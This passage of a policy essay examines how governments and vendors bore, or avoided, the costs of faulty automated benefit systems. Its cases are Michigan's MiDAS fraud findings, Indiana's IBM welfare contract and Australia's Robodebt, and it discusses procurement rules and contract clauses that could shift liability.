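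These claimants had the right to ask the agency to reconsider, then to appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and finally the state courts. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that people resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period by appealing, about 7% of the total, and did not challenge the other 62,784.

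### How many accusations were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that reviewers rejected 93% of the fraud findings they re-examined. In late 2016 they went back over 22,427 of the computer's findings and decided that 20,965 did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

Sources disagree about who these reviewers were. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), in its summary of an earlier appeal, records that the Sixth Circuit credited the state's Auditor General. The court was almost certainly mistaken. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the 2016 review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases as the first stage of the agency's own work. The Auditor General did audit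 the system, but that report, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), came out in February 2016, ten months before Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93%. Michigan Building Trades adds that the US Department of Labor took part in the review. So the figure comes from the organisation that made the accusations, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate its errors.

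A better figure for the whole period is the agency's final count from August 2017, which covers every case that nobody had appealed:

| | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The false discovery rate was 85% for fraud determinations made by computer alone. The false positive rate is unknown because the agency did not report how many honest claimants MiDAS had checked.

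A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They still had to repay the benefits, but not the large penalty, which was for lying. Some cases were reversed only because the evidence was worthless. In the cases the agency reviewed in early 2017, 72% of reversals were due to averaging, which the Department of Labor had by then disallowed. The agency dropped those cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so a few people who had cheated may have benefited.

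Investigators seem to have prevented some errors, since the reversal rate was much lower where they were involved, though they may have received stronger cases. The district court found that staff sometimes applied the same logic trees as the software, and an official who has to treat an unanswered form as fraud will make the same mistakes. Requiring a human in the process would do little good unless that person could ignore the rule and investigate.

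The number of bankruptcies is much less certain. Gilman gives two figures, over 1,000 from the magazine Undark and over 11,000 from the news site The Markup. Neither figure has official support. The agency's reports on its review don't count bankruptcies, and Batchelder wrote that many of the accused ended up bankrupt but gave no total. The only cases she identified were those of Cahoo and two of her fellow plaintiffs.

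### What the agency gained from its errors

The penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year, according to Gilman. Penalties and interest went into a fund. Michigan Public reported that this money had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Batchelder attributes a $152 million increase to the period when MiDAS was running, but that is the difference between the 2011 and 2016 figures, so some of the money may have come in before or after that period.

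Michigan made money whenever a wrongly accused person paid, and it kept the money unless somebody forced it to reconsider. Checking cases more carefully would have increased wage costs and reduced revenue. The state's incentives were therefore worse than in the simple model, where a builder loses something from an error or, at worst, loses nothing.

The agency had plainly weakened its own safeguards, although none of this proves that officials wanted false accusations. CSG had advised it to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences for claimants were too harsh. That hesitation was sensible, because Michigan's penalty was four times the benefit, while most states charged 10% to 15%. Many of the accused never paid anything, and the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it reversed in early 2017.

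Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, testified that she turned off the automatic findings in August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. By then claimants had filed a federal lawsuit, and the Department of Labor had begun asking questions. In November the department reported that the agency's practices violated federal law. The legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

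### What the state paid

By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million to people it had wrongly accused. The refunds only returned money that the state should never have taken, and claimants had to sue to get anything more.

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. He then sued, and three weeks later, in September 2015, the agency declared its findings void. It later returned the money.

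His case took more than eight years. The state argued that he could not claim damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution because unemployment law gave him other remedies. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three. The court held that people can sue the state for damages for such breaches unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. It considered an appeal against a benefits decision inadequate because Bauserman was complaining about how the agency had used MiDAS to take his property. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed courts to award damages, but found that this case did not meet it.

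The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were to share the money, or up to about $6,600 each on average before legal fees. The judge called it a "100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Not everyone qualified, and the Supreme Court had already removed one original plaintiff because he had missed a six-month deadline for notifying the state of his claim.

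A larger settlement, in *Saunders*, concerns the agency's demands during the pandemic for repayment from people whose appeals it had not yet resolved. It provides $55 million and affects more than 23,000 workers. The settlement became final in May 2025, when a judge also let the agency resume collecting certain overpayments, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The $55 million is not part of the cost of the 2013–2015 accusations, but it suggests that the agency paid for those wrongful collections too late to prevent further ones during the pandemic.

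The officials who ran MiDAS did not pay for either settlement. The legislature set aside the $20 million in 2022, and the agency said in *Court gives preliminary approval to pandemic-era class action settlement* (2024) that it would ask the legislature for the $55 million. This kind of liability makes the state as a whole bear more of the harm, but puts much less pressure on the people who choose the software.

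### Suing the companies

In 2017, Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sued 19 agency employees and the vendors FAST, CSG and SAS.

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments rather than private companies. Section 1983, a federal law, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising state authority. A company can be sued under it only if it is a "state actor", which broadly means its conduct is fairly attributable to the state. A company can become a state actor by working closely with officials.

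SAS was out of the case by December 2020. FAST and CSG argued that they were not state actors and had not caused the harm, because the agency had made every important decision. Some evidence supported this argument. The agency's project manager testified that the agency had sole control over the logic trees. CSG had also recommended that the agency use a clearer questionnaire and have a human examiner check the computer's proposed decisions, but the agency did neither.

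In 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected these defences in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS, trained the staff and agreed that its letter templates would meet legal requirements for delivery. In the earlier ruling, the judge had compared FAST's position to "just following orders". CSG was a harder case, because advisers are not usually liable merely for giving advice. But CSG had also run the project office, mentored agency staff and monitored the system's performance. It had also helped to write the specification, which required MiDAS to decide every type of issue without staff.

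CSG relied on *Lucas v. Ulliance*, an earlier Michigan case. Ulliance had a state contract to report health professionals whose impairments might endanger the public. After it reported some of them, the state suspended their licences without a hearing. The court dismissed the claim against Ulliance because the company had only made the reports its contract required and had no influence over the suspensions. The judge in *Cahoo* thought that FAST and CSG had worked far more closely with the state and that wrongful findings were a foreseeable result of what they had built and recommended. He ruled that a jury could find them liable.

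No jury heard the case. The district court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, because the claims depended on whether each person had actually received notice. The lawsuit was left with four plaintiffs, although the same set of rules had harmed tens of thousands of people.

The last two officials left the case because of qualified immunity, which protects government employees from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the case continue, on the understanding that MiDAS had cut off benefits without a hearing. By 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost money only months or years after the fraud findings, when they could in theory already have appealed. The majority knew of no earlier case that clearly prohibited this, so it granted the officials immunity, although it agreed that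 MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". Batchelder objected that the fraud finding itself had deprived the plaintiffs of their rights, so a chance to appeal afterwards came too late.

Private companies cannot claim qualified immunity, so only the two vendors remained as defendants. Gilman reports that one settled for $120,000 and the other for $60,000 in January 2024.

Together these settlements equal 0.4% of the $47 million that MiDAS cost, while the state's refunds and the Bauserman settlement come to almost $41 million. This comparison cannot show that the vendors paid these plaintiffs too little, because the settlements exceed the roughly $100,000 that the agency had demanded from the four of them. The total is small because so few people could sue. The $47 million was not all profit for the vendors, and it paid for much more than fraud detection. The settlements also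 exclude seven years of legal bills and any contracts the companies lost.

The agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings. As a rough estimate, if each caused just $1,000 of harm, the total was $44 million, and the vendors' settlements covered about 0.4% of it. A builder that expected to bear only that share would spend a dollar on precautions only if it prevented nearly $250 of harm. Legal bills and lost contracts would raise the share, but they would have to be very large to bring it close to 100%.

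The reasoning that kept the vendors in the case also gives companies a perverse incentive to deliver the software and keep their distance, because working closely with an agency makes them easier to sue. It discourages them from monitoring the results too, since the judge thought CSG's monitoring should have alerted it to the problem. An agency that supervises its vendor closely, as a careful buyer should, makes the vendor a state actor and may have to pay more for the work. Claimants would be safer if both the agency and the vendor watched the system closely, but their constitutional claim against the vendor is weaker when neither does.

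Detailed instructions from an agency can also help protect a builder from liability. The judge found FAST's argument about causation stronger than CSG's, because FAST may have had little control over the policies it programmed. A vendor might conclude that it should code what the agency asks for and not raise any doubts.

This incentive may be weak. It rests on pretrial rulings in one district court, and most vendors probably worry more about their next contract than about a $60,000 settlement. The incentive would disappear if a statute made builders liable for defined failures, such as averaging wages or treating an unanswered form as fraud, whether or not they counted as state actors. Michigan's 2017 law restricts the agency but does not change the companies' liability. Claimants can seldom rely on the vendor's contract, because agreements like the one between Indiana and IBM give them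 no right to enforce it.

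## Indiana and IBM: what a public purchase contract can require

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system. The contract, which was more than 160 pages long without its attachments, let the state charge IBM for several kinds of failure. Indiana cancelled it within three years and, after nine years in court, won $78 million. Claimants who had lost benefits could recover nothing under the contract because one of its clauses barred them from enforcing it.

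Governor Mitch Daniels had called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. A caseworker in a county office used to guide each family from application to decision. In the new system, people applied online or by phone, and call-centre staff took whatever task came next in a computerised queue. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the private call centres, according to *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023). The state still made the final decision on eligibility, and IBM delegated most of the daily work with claimants to a subcontractor, ACS.

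### What went wrong for claimants

IBM launched the system in 12 counties in October 2007. Call-centre failures and late decisions appeared immediately, but the state approved two expansions, and by May 2008 the system covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties.

IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so claimants had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper. Wu and Meyer report that about 11,000 documents were waiting for attention in December 2007, and that by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. An application could require 20 to 30 documents. The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose Indiana branch challenged the rejection letters in court, says that if one document was missing, the agency rejected the application and wrote that the claimant had "failed to cooperate". The letter did not name the missing document. A claimant whose bank statement the call centre had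 lost could therefore be blamed for not sending it and not know what to resend.

Wu and Meyer measured the effect using records of nearly 3 million recipients. They compared counties that got the new system with those that did not, leaving out the two most populous. A year after launch, the system had reduced the number of people on food stamps by 15%, cash assistance by 24% and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by 4%. Families on cash assistance had to prove their eligibility most often, which gave the system more chances to lose their papers. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the state scrapped the system.

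Some of the people who left the programmes may not have been eligible. But those who dropped out when they had to renew their benefits were needier than average, with lower incomes and more disability, and a good eligibility check would not screen out such people. At the first application, by contrast, the system mostly deterred less needy people.

### Which failures cost IBM money

The contract included penalties for inaccurate processing, but they applied only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. The Indiana Supreme Court noted in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) that the two sides had made some of the other penalties apply earlier. IBM paid penalties during the rollout for missing its timeliness targets.

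Wu and Meyer, citing Eubanks, report that call-centre workers who had fallen far behind sometimes recommended denying applications just to appear to meet their deadlines. Staff in any overloaded office may do the same, so this doesn't prove that the penalties caused the denials, but the contract gave IBM little financial reason to stop the practice.

The penalties were also meant to estimate the state's financial loss, not the claimant's. A family wrongly refused food stamps goes without groceries, but the state loses nothing because the federal government pays for the benefit. Wrongly refusing a Medicaid claim even saves the state its share of the cost.

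The state's satisfaction was another measure of IBM's performance, and for a long time the state was satisfied. In October 2008 the official in charge gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a customer survey. Five months later the agency, under a new head, sent IBM a list of 36 problems. Then, after complaints from claimants, their lawyers and others, federal Medicaid officials wrote that Indiana was breaking federal rules. In October 2009 the state gave notice that it was cancelling the contract, and it moved eligibility work back to local offices.

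### Who recovered money

Indiana and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010. The trial judge thought neither deserved to win and blamed "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012). He awarded IBM about $62 million in all.

In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court overturned his main finding and held that IBM's failures, taken together, were serious enough to justify cancelling the contract. IBM had blamed the recession, floods and a surge of applications for a new state health plan. The court answered that IBM had not used the contract's procedures for seeking relief from the recession and floods, and that the state had already paid it extra for the surge. IBM also argued that the real mistake was the state's plan to end face-to-face meetings. The court replied that IBM would presumably not have signed if it had thought the plan unworkable. That is a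 fair answer between two large organisations, but the state chose the design, and claimants had not agreed to the plan or the contract.

A second trial judge then calculated the damages, which the Indiana Supreme Court upheld in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019):

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Indiana's direct losses | $125 million |
| Indiana's indirect losses | $3 million |
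| Fees owed to IBM for subcontracts the state took over | −$40 million |
| Fees owed to IBM for equipment the state kept | −$9.5 million |
| Fees owed to IBM for extra work | −$0.3 million |
| IBM owes Indiana | $78.2 million |

Most of the $125 million covered higher payments to subcontractors under the state's replacement system, according to The Columbian. IBM had received more than $437 million before the cancellation, so it kept roughly $359 million, though it must have spent much of that running the service.

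None of the damages were for claimants. Some Medicaid recipients sued IBM, ACS and two other subcontractors, arguing that the contracts existed for their benefit. People who did not sign a contract can enforce it as third-party beneficiaries if the parties intended to give them that right. Indiana and IBM had written in their agreement that nobody else would have any rights under it. In *Bowman et al v. International Business Machines Corporation et al* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana therefore dismissed the breach of contract claim against ACS, as it had already done for IBM. Those rulings did not decide the recipients' other claims, for negligence and due process violations.

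After dropping IBM, Indiana hired ACS directly and gave it even more protection. Under the new contract, ACS was not liable "in contract, tort, or otherwise" for benefits that clients lost through a final eligibility decision.

Claimants did better against the state. In March 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court held that the denial letters were unconstitutional because they did not give the specific reason, according to *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) in Case Clips, a bulletin from the state's court service. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide on relief for claimants. It also ruled that the agency could still refuse food stamps to people who had actually failed to cooperate.

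### What each clause would make costly

An accuracy threshold makes wrong decisions costly for the vendor if it applies from the first day and counts wrongful denials separately from overpayments. The penalty for errors must also outweigh any penalty for lateness. Suppose a vendor pays $50 for each late decision and can avoid this by refusing the application. If 60% of these hasty refusals are wrong and the buyer rechecks 5% of all refusals, it will catch errors in 3% of the hasty ones. A $50 penalty for each error found would then cost the vendor an average of only $1.50 per hasty refusal. The penalty would have to exceed about $1,667 per error found for hasty refusals to cost the vendor more than late decisions.

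Even good penalties can fail, because staff work towards whatever the contract measures. The Columbian reported that the judge who calculated Indiana's damages said paying subcontractors fixed sums instead of incentives had addressed shortcomings in the IBM arrangement.

When payment depends on passing a test, errors cost the vendor money while they are still cheap to fix. Indiana had a pilot, but its failure did not stop the expansion. A stronger clause would withhold payment and permission to expand until an independent caseworker had confirmed that the system decided a sample of real cases correctly. The buyer would have to pay to keep the old system running in the meantime, and a governor who has promised reform may not want to wait.

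Audit access exposes errors that the vendor would otherwise have no reason to report. AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* recommends making conditions on vendors legally enforceable, with failure to meet them as grounds to void the contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports that cities often had to sign a contract before they could use the system, so audit access has to be settled early. For a risk score like COMPAS, access to documentation and logs would let an outside expert check the weights, which Loomis could not do. But an audit has little effect if the only people who can read it are pleased with the vendor. IBM's contract already provided for audits by the state, and officials went on praising the project.

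A vendor's indemnity is a promise to cover the buyer's losses if somebody sues, so its value depends on whether affected people can sue the buyer successfully. Michigan paid far more for the errors of MiDAS than the vendors did, and a broad indemnity could have shifted much of that cost to them. It would also have given Michigan less reason to avoid mistakes of its own.

A liability cap removes a vendor's financial reason to prevent harm above the cap, because the vendor pays nothing for it. IBM's contract capped its liability at $125 million for direct losses and $3 million for indirect ones, and the final award reached both limits. Justice Geoffrey Slaughter, dissenting in part in 2019, thought the cost of the state's new system was an indirect loss because IBM had never agreed to provide that system. On his view, the award would have dropped to $3 million, and after the deductions Indiana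 would have owed IBM about $47 million. How much a vendor pays can therefore depend heavily on whether a court classifies a loss as direct or indirect.

The contract could give claimants rights that make a wrongful denial cost the vendor money, even when it saves the agency money. It could require the vendor to pay the claimant a fixed sum for each wrongful denial, on top of the benefit owed, and to name the missing document in every refusal. Claimants would need to be able to enforce these terms themselves, since the agency may see no reason to. The agency should pay when its own rules caused the error, to be fair to the vendor.

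Terminating a contract over persistent failure costs the buyer money as well as the vendor. Indiana could cancel for any reason, but it still owed IBM nearly $50 million for subcontracts and equipment, and it kept several of the same subcontractors because it still needed people to process applications. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends writing decommissioning triggers into the contract. A trigger could, for instance, suspend automatic refusals whenever appeals judges overturned more than a fixed share of them, so that officials could act without first admitting a mistake.

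### What governments actually sign

EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated*, a 2023 report by an American privacy group, collected 621 state contracts for AI or automated decision systems, worth up to $720 million. The Federation of American Scientists later analysed these contracts and warned that bad contracts can lock in secrecy and dependence on one vendor for years. NASPO's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), a notice from the association of state purchasing officials, describes state and local AI contracts as overwhelmingly lacking terms on transparency, fairness and accountability.

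City employees interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* often used the vendor's standard agreement as the starting point for a contract. One purchasing specialist did negotiate over whether a vendor would pay if someone sued the city for bias. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract entitled it to five support phone calls. The study concluded that the contracts specified what cities had to pay but required little of vendors when their systems harmed people.

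Cities acquire many AI tools without negotiating terms. They tend to apply their purchasing checks only above a price threshold, so an employee can start using a free or cheap tool without any review. The low price does not reduce the harm to a person the tool misjudges.

### Rules that now bind public buyers

The White House budget office issued memo M-25-22 in April 2025 for federal agencies buying AI. Agencies must avoid depending on one vendor, keep their rights over government data and secure the access they need to monitor a system's performance. A companion memo, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a federal benefit. For those, agencies must test the system before using it, assess its effects, train the people who oversee it and offer those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

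The memos tell agencies what to obtain from vendors but provide no compensation for wronged claimants. They also cover only what federal agencies buy, so they don't apply to a state welfare contract like Indiana's, even though federal money pays for most of the benefits.

A further memo, M-26-04, added to these rules in December 2025. It requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under the executive order behind it, a vendor that breaks those terms and does not correct the violation must pay for its model's removal. M-25-22 has no such penalty for a vendor whose system wrongly denies people benefits, although a similar clause would suit that case well.

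Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, on matters such as whether the system affects access to services and whether people can challenge its decisions. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, including human involvement in decisions. The department must publish the assessment and keep the right to inspect and test proprietary software. The directive covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, which matters because the harm from MiDAS and the Indiana system did not depend on AI.

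Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared one such assessment with the experience of applicants. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary visas by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The researchers read the department's assessment and an outside review of it, then analysed what applicants wrote about the visa process on Reddit. They found three gaps:

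- The department had published information about the system, but applicants still could not tell how it judged them, so they pieced together theories from one another's results.
- The assessment presented one procedure for everybody, while applicants' experience depended on their nationality and position in the world.
- Waiting was a serious burden in itself, affecting families and jobs, and the assessment did not capture it properly.

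People who post about visas online are probably more worried or unlucky than the average applicant, and they cannot know which software affected their case, so the study is weak evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. It does show that a department can complete its assessment without giving applicants anything that helps them contest a refusal. The third gap is roughly the reverse of Indiana's problem, because IBM's contract measured delay closely but neglected wrong decisions.

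The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the buyer as well as the builder. It classes systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The builder must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and a buyer could copy that figure into the contract as a minimum. A public body using such a system has to:

- assign trained people to oversee it and monitor how it works
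- keep its logs for at least six months
- register its use in an EU database
- tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them
- assess the risks to their fundamental rights before first use, including what it will do if those risks materialise and how people can complain.

People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. However, the Act gives them no right to compensation, and each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not cover a European MiDAS.

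### New York City's missing inventory

A contract rule cannot govern a tool the government does not know it has. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited a sample of New York City agencies, including the police, the schools and the child welfare agency, and found that the city's AI governance was incomplete and ad hoc. A 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

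The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But it had no complete inventory and no consistent standards across agencies. Agencies reported their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary. An agency that had bought a poor system could therefore avoid embarrassment by not reporting it or, where the risk assessment was voluntary, by not asking for one.

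The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about its AI. This is probably the most damaging gap, because the federal government learned about Indiana's failures largely from complaints. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate the tools and take complaints. The law required the city to create it by June 2026, but by late summer the city had only set aside money for six positions. City officials say their latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which may mean better reporting, more tools or both. DiNapoli had criticised his own state's government on similar grounds the year before.

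### What demanding terms cost the buyer

Slaughter warned in his 2019 dissent that vendors would respond to the IBM ruling by refusing to work with Indiana or by charging more for the risk. He admitted that nobody could know how large the effect would be. He objected to making a vendor pay for something it had not promised, so his argument applies less to penalties the contract sets out clearly.

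Part of a higher price is also a cost that claimants used to bear. Suppose a vendor expects its errors to cause $2 million of harm, and a new clause makes it pay for all of it. If spending $500,000 on better checks would prevent $1.5 million of the harm, the vendor can cover its costs by adding $1 million to its bid instead of $2 million, and a competitor may force it to. The government then pays $1 million more than before, while claimants are $2 million better off because they avoid $1.5 million of harm and are compensated for the remaining $500,000.

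The objection is stronger when the vendor cannot estimate the harm, because it will then raise its price to cover the uncertainty or not bid. Large companies can absorb a bad result and employ lawyers to negotiate the terms, but a liability of $125 million would bankrupt most small ones. Heavy terms could therefore leave a government with only a few large suppliers, which would have less reason to offer a good price or a good system.

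The Federation of American Scientists proposes standard contract clauses, fact sheets from vendors and closer review for riskier systems, following practice in San José and Colorado. Standard clauses should help small firms, which could prepare for one set of terms instead of negotiating new ones with every agency. Agencies could also set the liability cap as a multiple of the contract's price. That would keep small suppliers in the market, but it would protect people least when the tool is cheap, and cheap tools are also the most likely to escape review.

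## Robodebt: a government that built its own system

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded money from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients through an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. It later admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis. The government designed the rules, ran the system and collected the money itself, whereas in Michigan the agency and its vendors could blame each other when MiDAS failed. Even so, it took more than a decade to establish who had done what in Australia.

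The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and the law behind it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), officials at Human Services came up with the scheme in late 2014 and early 2015 to recover benefits from people who seemed to have under-reported their wages. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, authorised further work on it in February 2015. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget. Human Services expected it to save $1.2 billion (all sums in this section are in Australian dollars).

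### Why averaging was unlawful

Like MiDAS, Robodebt spread a person's earnings evenly over time, but it took annual income from tax records and divided it into equal fortnightly amounts. Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight, which an annual average cannot show.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia treated a debt raised under Robodebt as invalid if the government had assumed that someone earned more in a fortnight than they had reported, based this only on averaged tax data, and had no other evidence that the person earned a steady wage. Averaging was therefore lawful for someone known to earn the same amount every fortnight. Some people with invalid debts did owe money. When officials recalculated their debts from better evidence, the new figure was at least as large as the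 amount they had already collected.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually contacted the recipient, looked for information from third parties and averaged income only as a last resort. Human Services could manage fewer than 30,000 of these investigations a year. The new scheme was supposed to carry out about 867,000 checks in three years, roughly ten times as many per year, without a matching increase in staff.

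It managed this by making recipients do the investigating. The government wrote to tell them that their tax records differed from what they had reported, and asked them to confirm or correct the figures. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find enough evidence, the system used the average and the government demanded repayment. It could take the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Reviews went back as far as 2010, so some people had to find payslips and bank statements that were years old. In the pilot, 60% of people did not respond, and the projected savings depended on applying averages to people like them.

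### Five years of legal warnings

Social Services' own lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The document Morrison signed in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet five weeks later said no new legislation would be needed and did not mention averaging.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed, so no court ruled on the question and each win cancelled only one debt.

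In January 2017, after heavy press criticism, staff at Human Services began to seek advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the request most likely lapsed because Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, did not want to "scare the horses". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, was examining the scheme at the time. He reported in April that it complied with the law, but a senior official had misled his office. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, two months after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, found parts of the method unlawful.

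A legal opinion would have cost very little compared with the $1.2 billion that Human Services hoped to save, but an honest one would probably have ended the scheme. An agency can have a strong reason to avoid even a cheap check if it suspects the answer will go against it. In the simple model at the start, by contrast, a builder skips a check because it costs too much.

### The report that PwC never delivered

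Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, called the consulting firm PwC on 31 January 2017 about reviewing the scheme's many operational problems. The contract required a final report. PwC had nearly finished it by May, when it gave a draft to one official and presented its findings to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge. PwC never delivered the final report, but the department still paid the full fee.

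The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found the unfinished report damning. According to the draft, the scheme had failed, it would not achieve its savings, and a significant percentage of its debts were inaccurate. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped the report to protect the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard further evidence and thought it more likely that Golightly had made the decision to stop the report without Campbell.

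The official who saw the draft testified that the presentation to Tudge was just as critical. But Cabinet secrecy protected the presentation, whereas a report might have leaked or been released under freedom of information. The minister therefore learned about errors that the people receiving the debts did not know about. PwC's report would have been useful to someone disputing a debt in 2017, although it would not have proved any particular debt invalid, because PwC was reviewing operations, not the law.

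### What the government repaid

Published totals for Robodebt differ mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.763 billion | Debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people and later cancelled |
| $751 million | The part of those debts that the government collected, from about 381,000 people |
| $721 million | Refunds the government announced in 2020 |
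| $112 million | First class action settlement (2021), including legal costs |
| $548.5 million | The most the government will pay under the second settlement (2026), including costs |

The $721 million figure comes from the government's first announcement, described in Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to refund 721 million in robo debts*. The court's later figure of $751 million is better. The government had already refunded $707.9 million when it agreed to the first settlement, so the $112 million mostly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. It came to less than $300 each for about 394,000 people.

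Some reports make the settlements sound far more generous. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) describes the earlier settlement as a payout of more than $1.8 billion, which seems to be the sum of the cancelled debts and the $112 million. Over $1 billion of that was money the government had demanded but never received. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a total cost of more than $2.4 billion, which appears to include the same cancelled debts. The government will actually pay at most $1.41 billion, and $751 million of that already belonged to the recipients. The extra cost to the government is about $660 million.

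Most of this extra cost comes from the second settlement, which claimants won only because new evidence emerged. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. A new government then set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which published thousands of documents. Two members of the class action used them to try to reopen the first settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had acted unlawfully and harmed people, either knowingly or with reckless indifference.

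The government agreed to another settlement in 2025, and the Federal Court of Australia approved it in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The settlement provides up to $475 million for compensation, of which $35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. That company was appealing, according to an August report, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026). Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or try to prove a larger loss, including up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some bereaved relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result.

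People had to register for the new settlement, which the first had not required. About 125,000 stand to receive compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, and any money left over returns to the government. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

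### Who feels a settlement paid by taxpayers?

Suppose a government had collected the same $751 million and cared only about its finances. It would keep the money if nobody exposed the scheme, but would refund everything and pay another $660 million if somebody did. On average it would gain unless the chance of exposure was above 53% (751 ÷ 1,411.5). With only the 2021 settlement, that threshold would have been 87%. This calculation leaves out running costs, lost votes and conscience, but it suggests that refunds with a little interest are a weak deterrent.

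As in Michigan, taxpayers paid for the settlements, not the officials responsible. Those officials could promise savings in the 2015 budget, while the settlement costs came only in 2021 and 2026. The class action was against the government as the officials' employer, and because it was settled, no court decided whether any of them had committed misfeasance. The size of the settlements may still persuade a finance ministry to insist on better checks.

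Making officials pay for their mistakes would also have drawbacks. No official could compensate more than a tiny fraction of 433,000 people, and honest officials might refuse to approve any automated system, even a good one. Punishing dishonesty is easier to defend because an official can avoid the penalty by telling the truth.

### Six referrals and two findings of corruption

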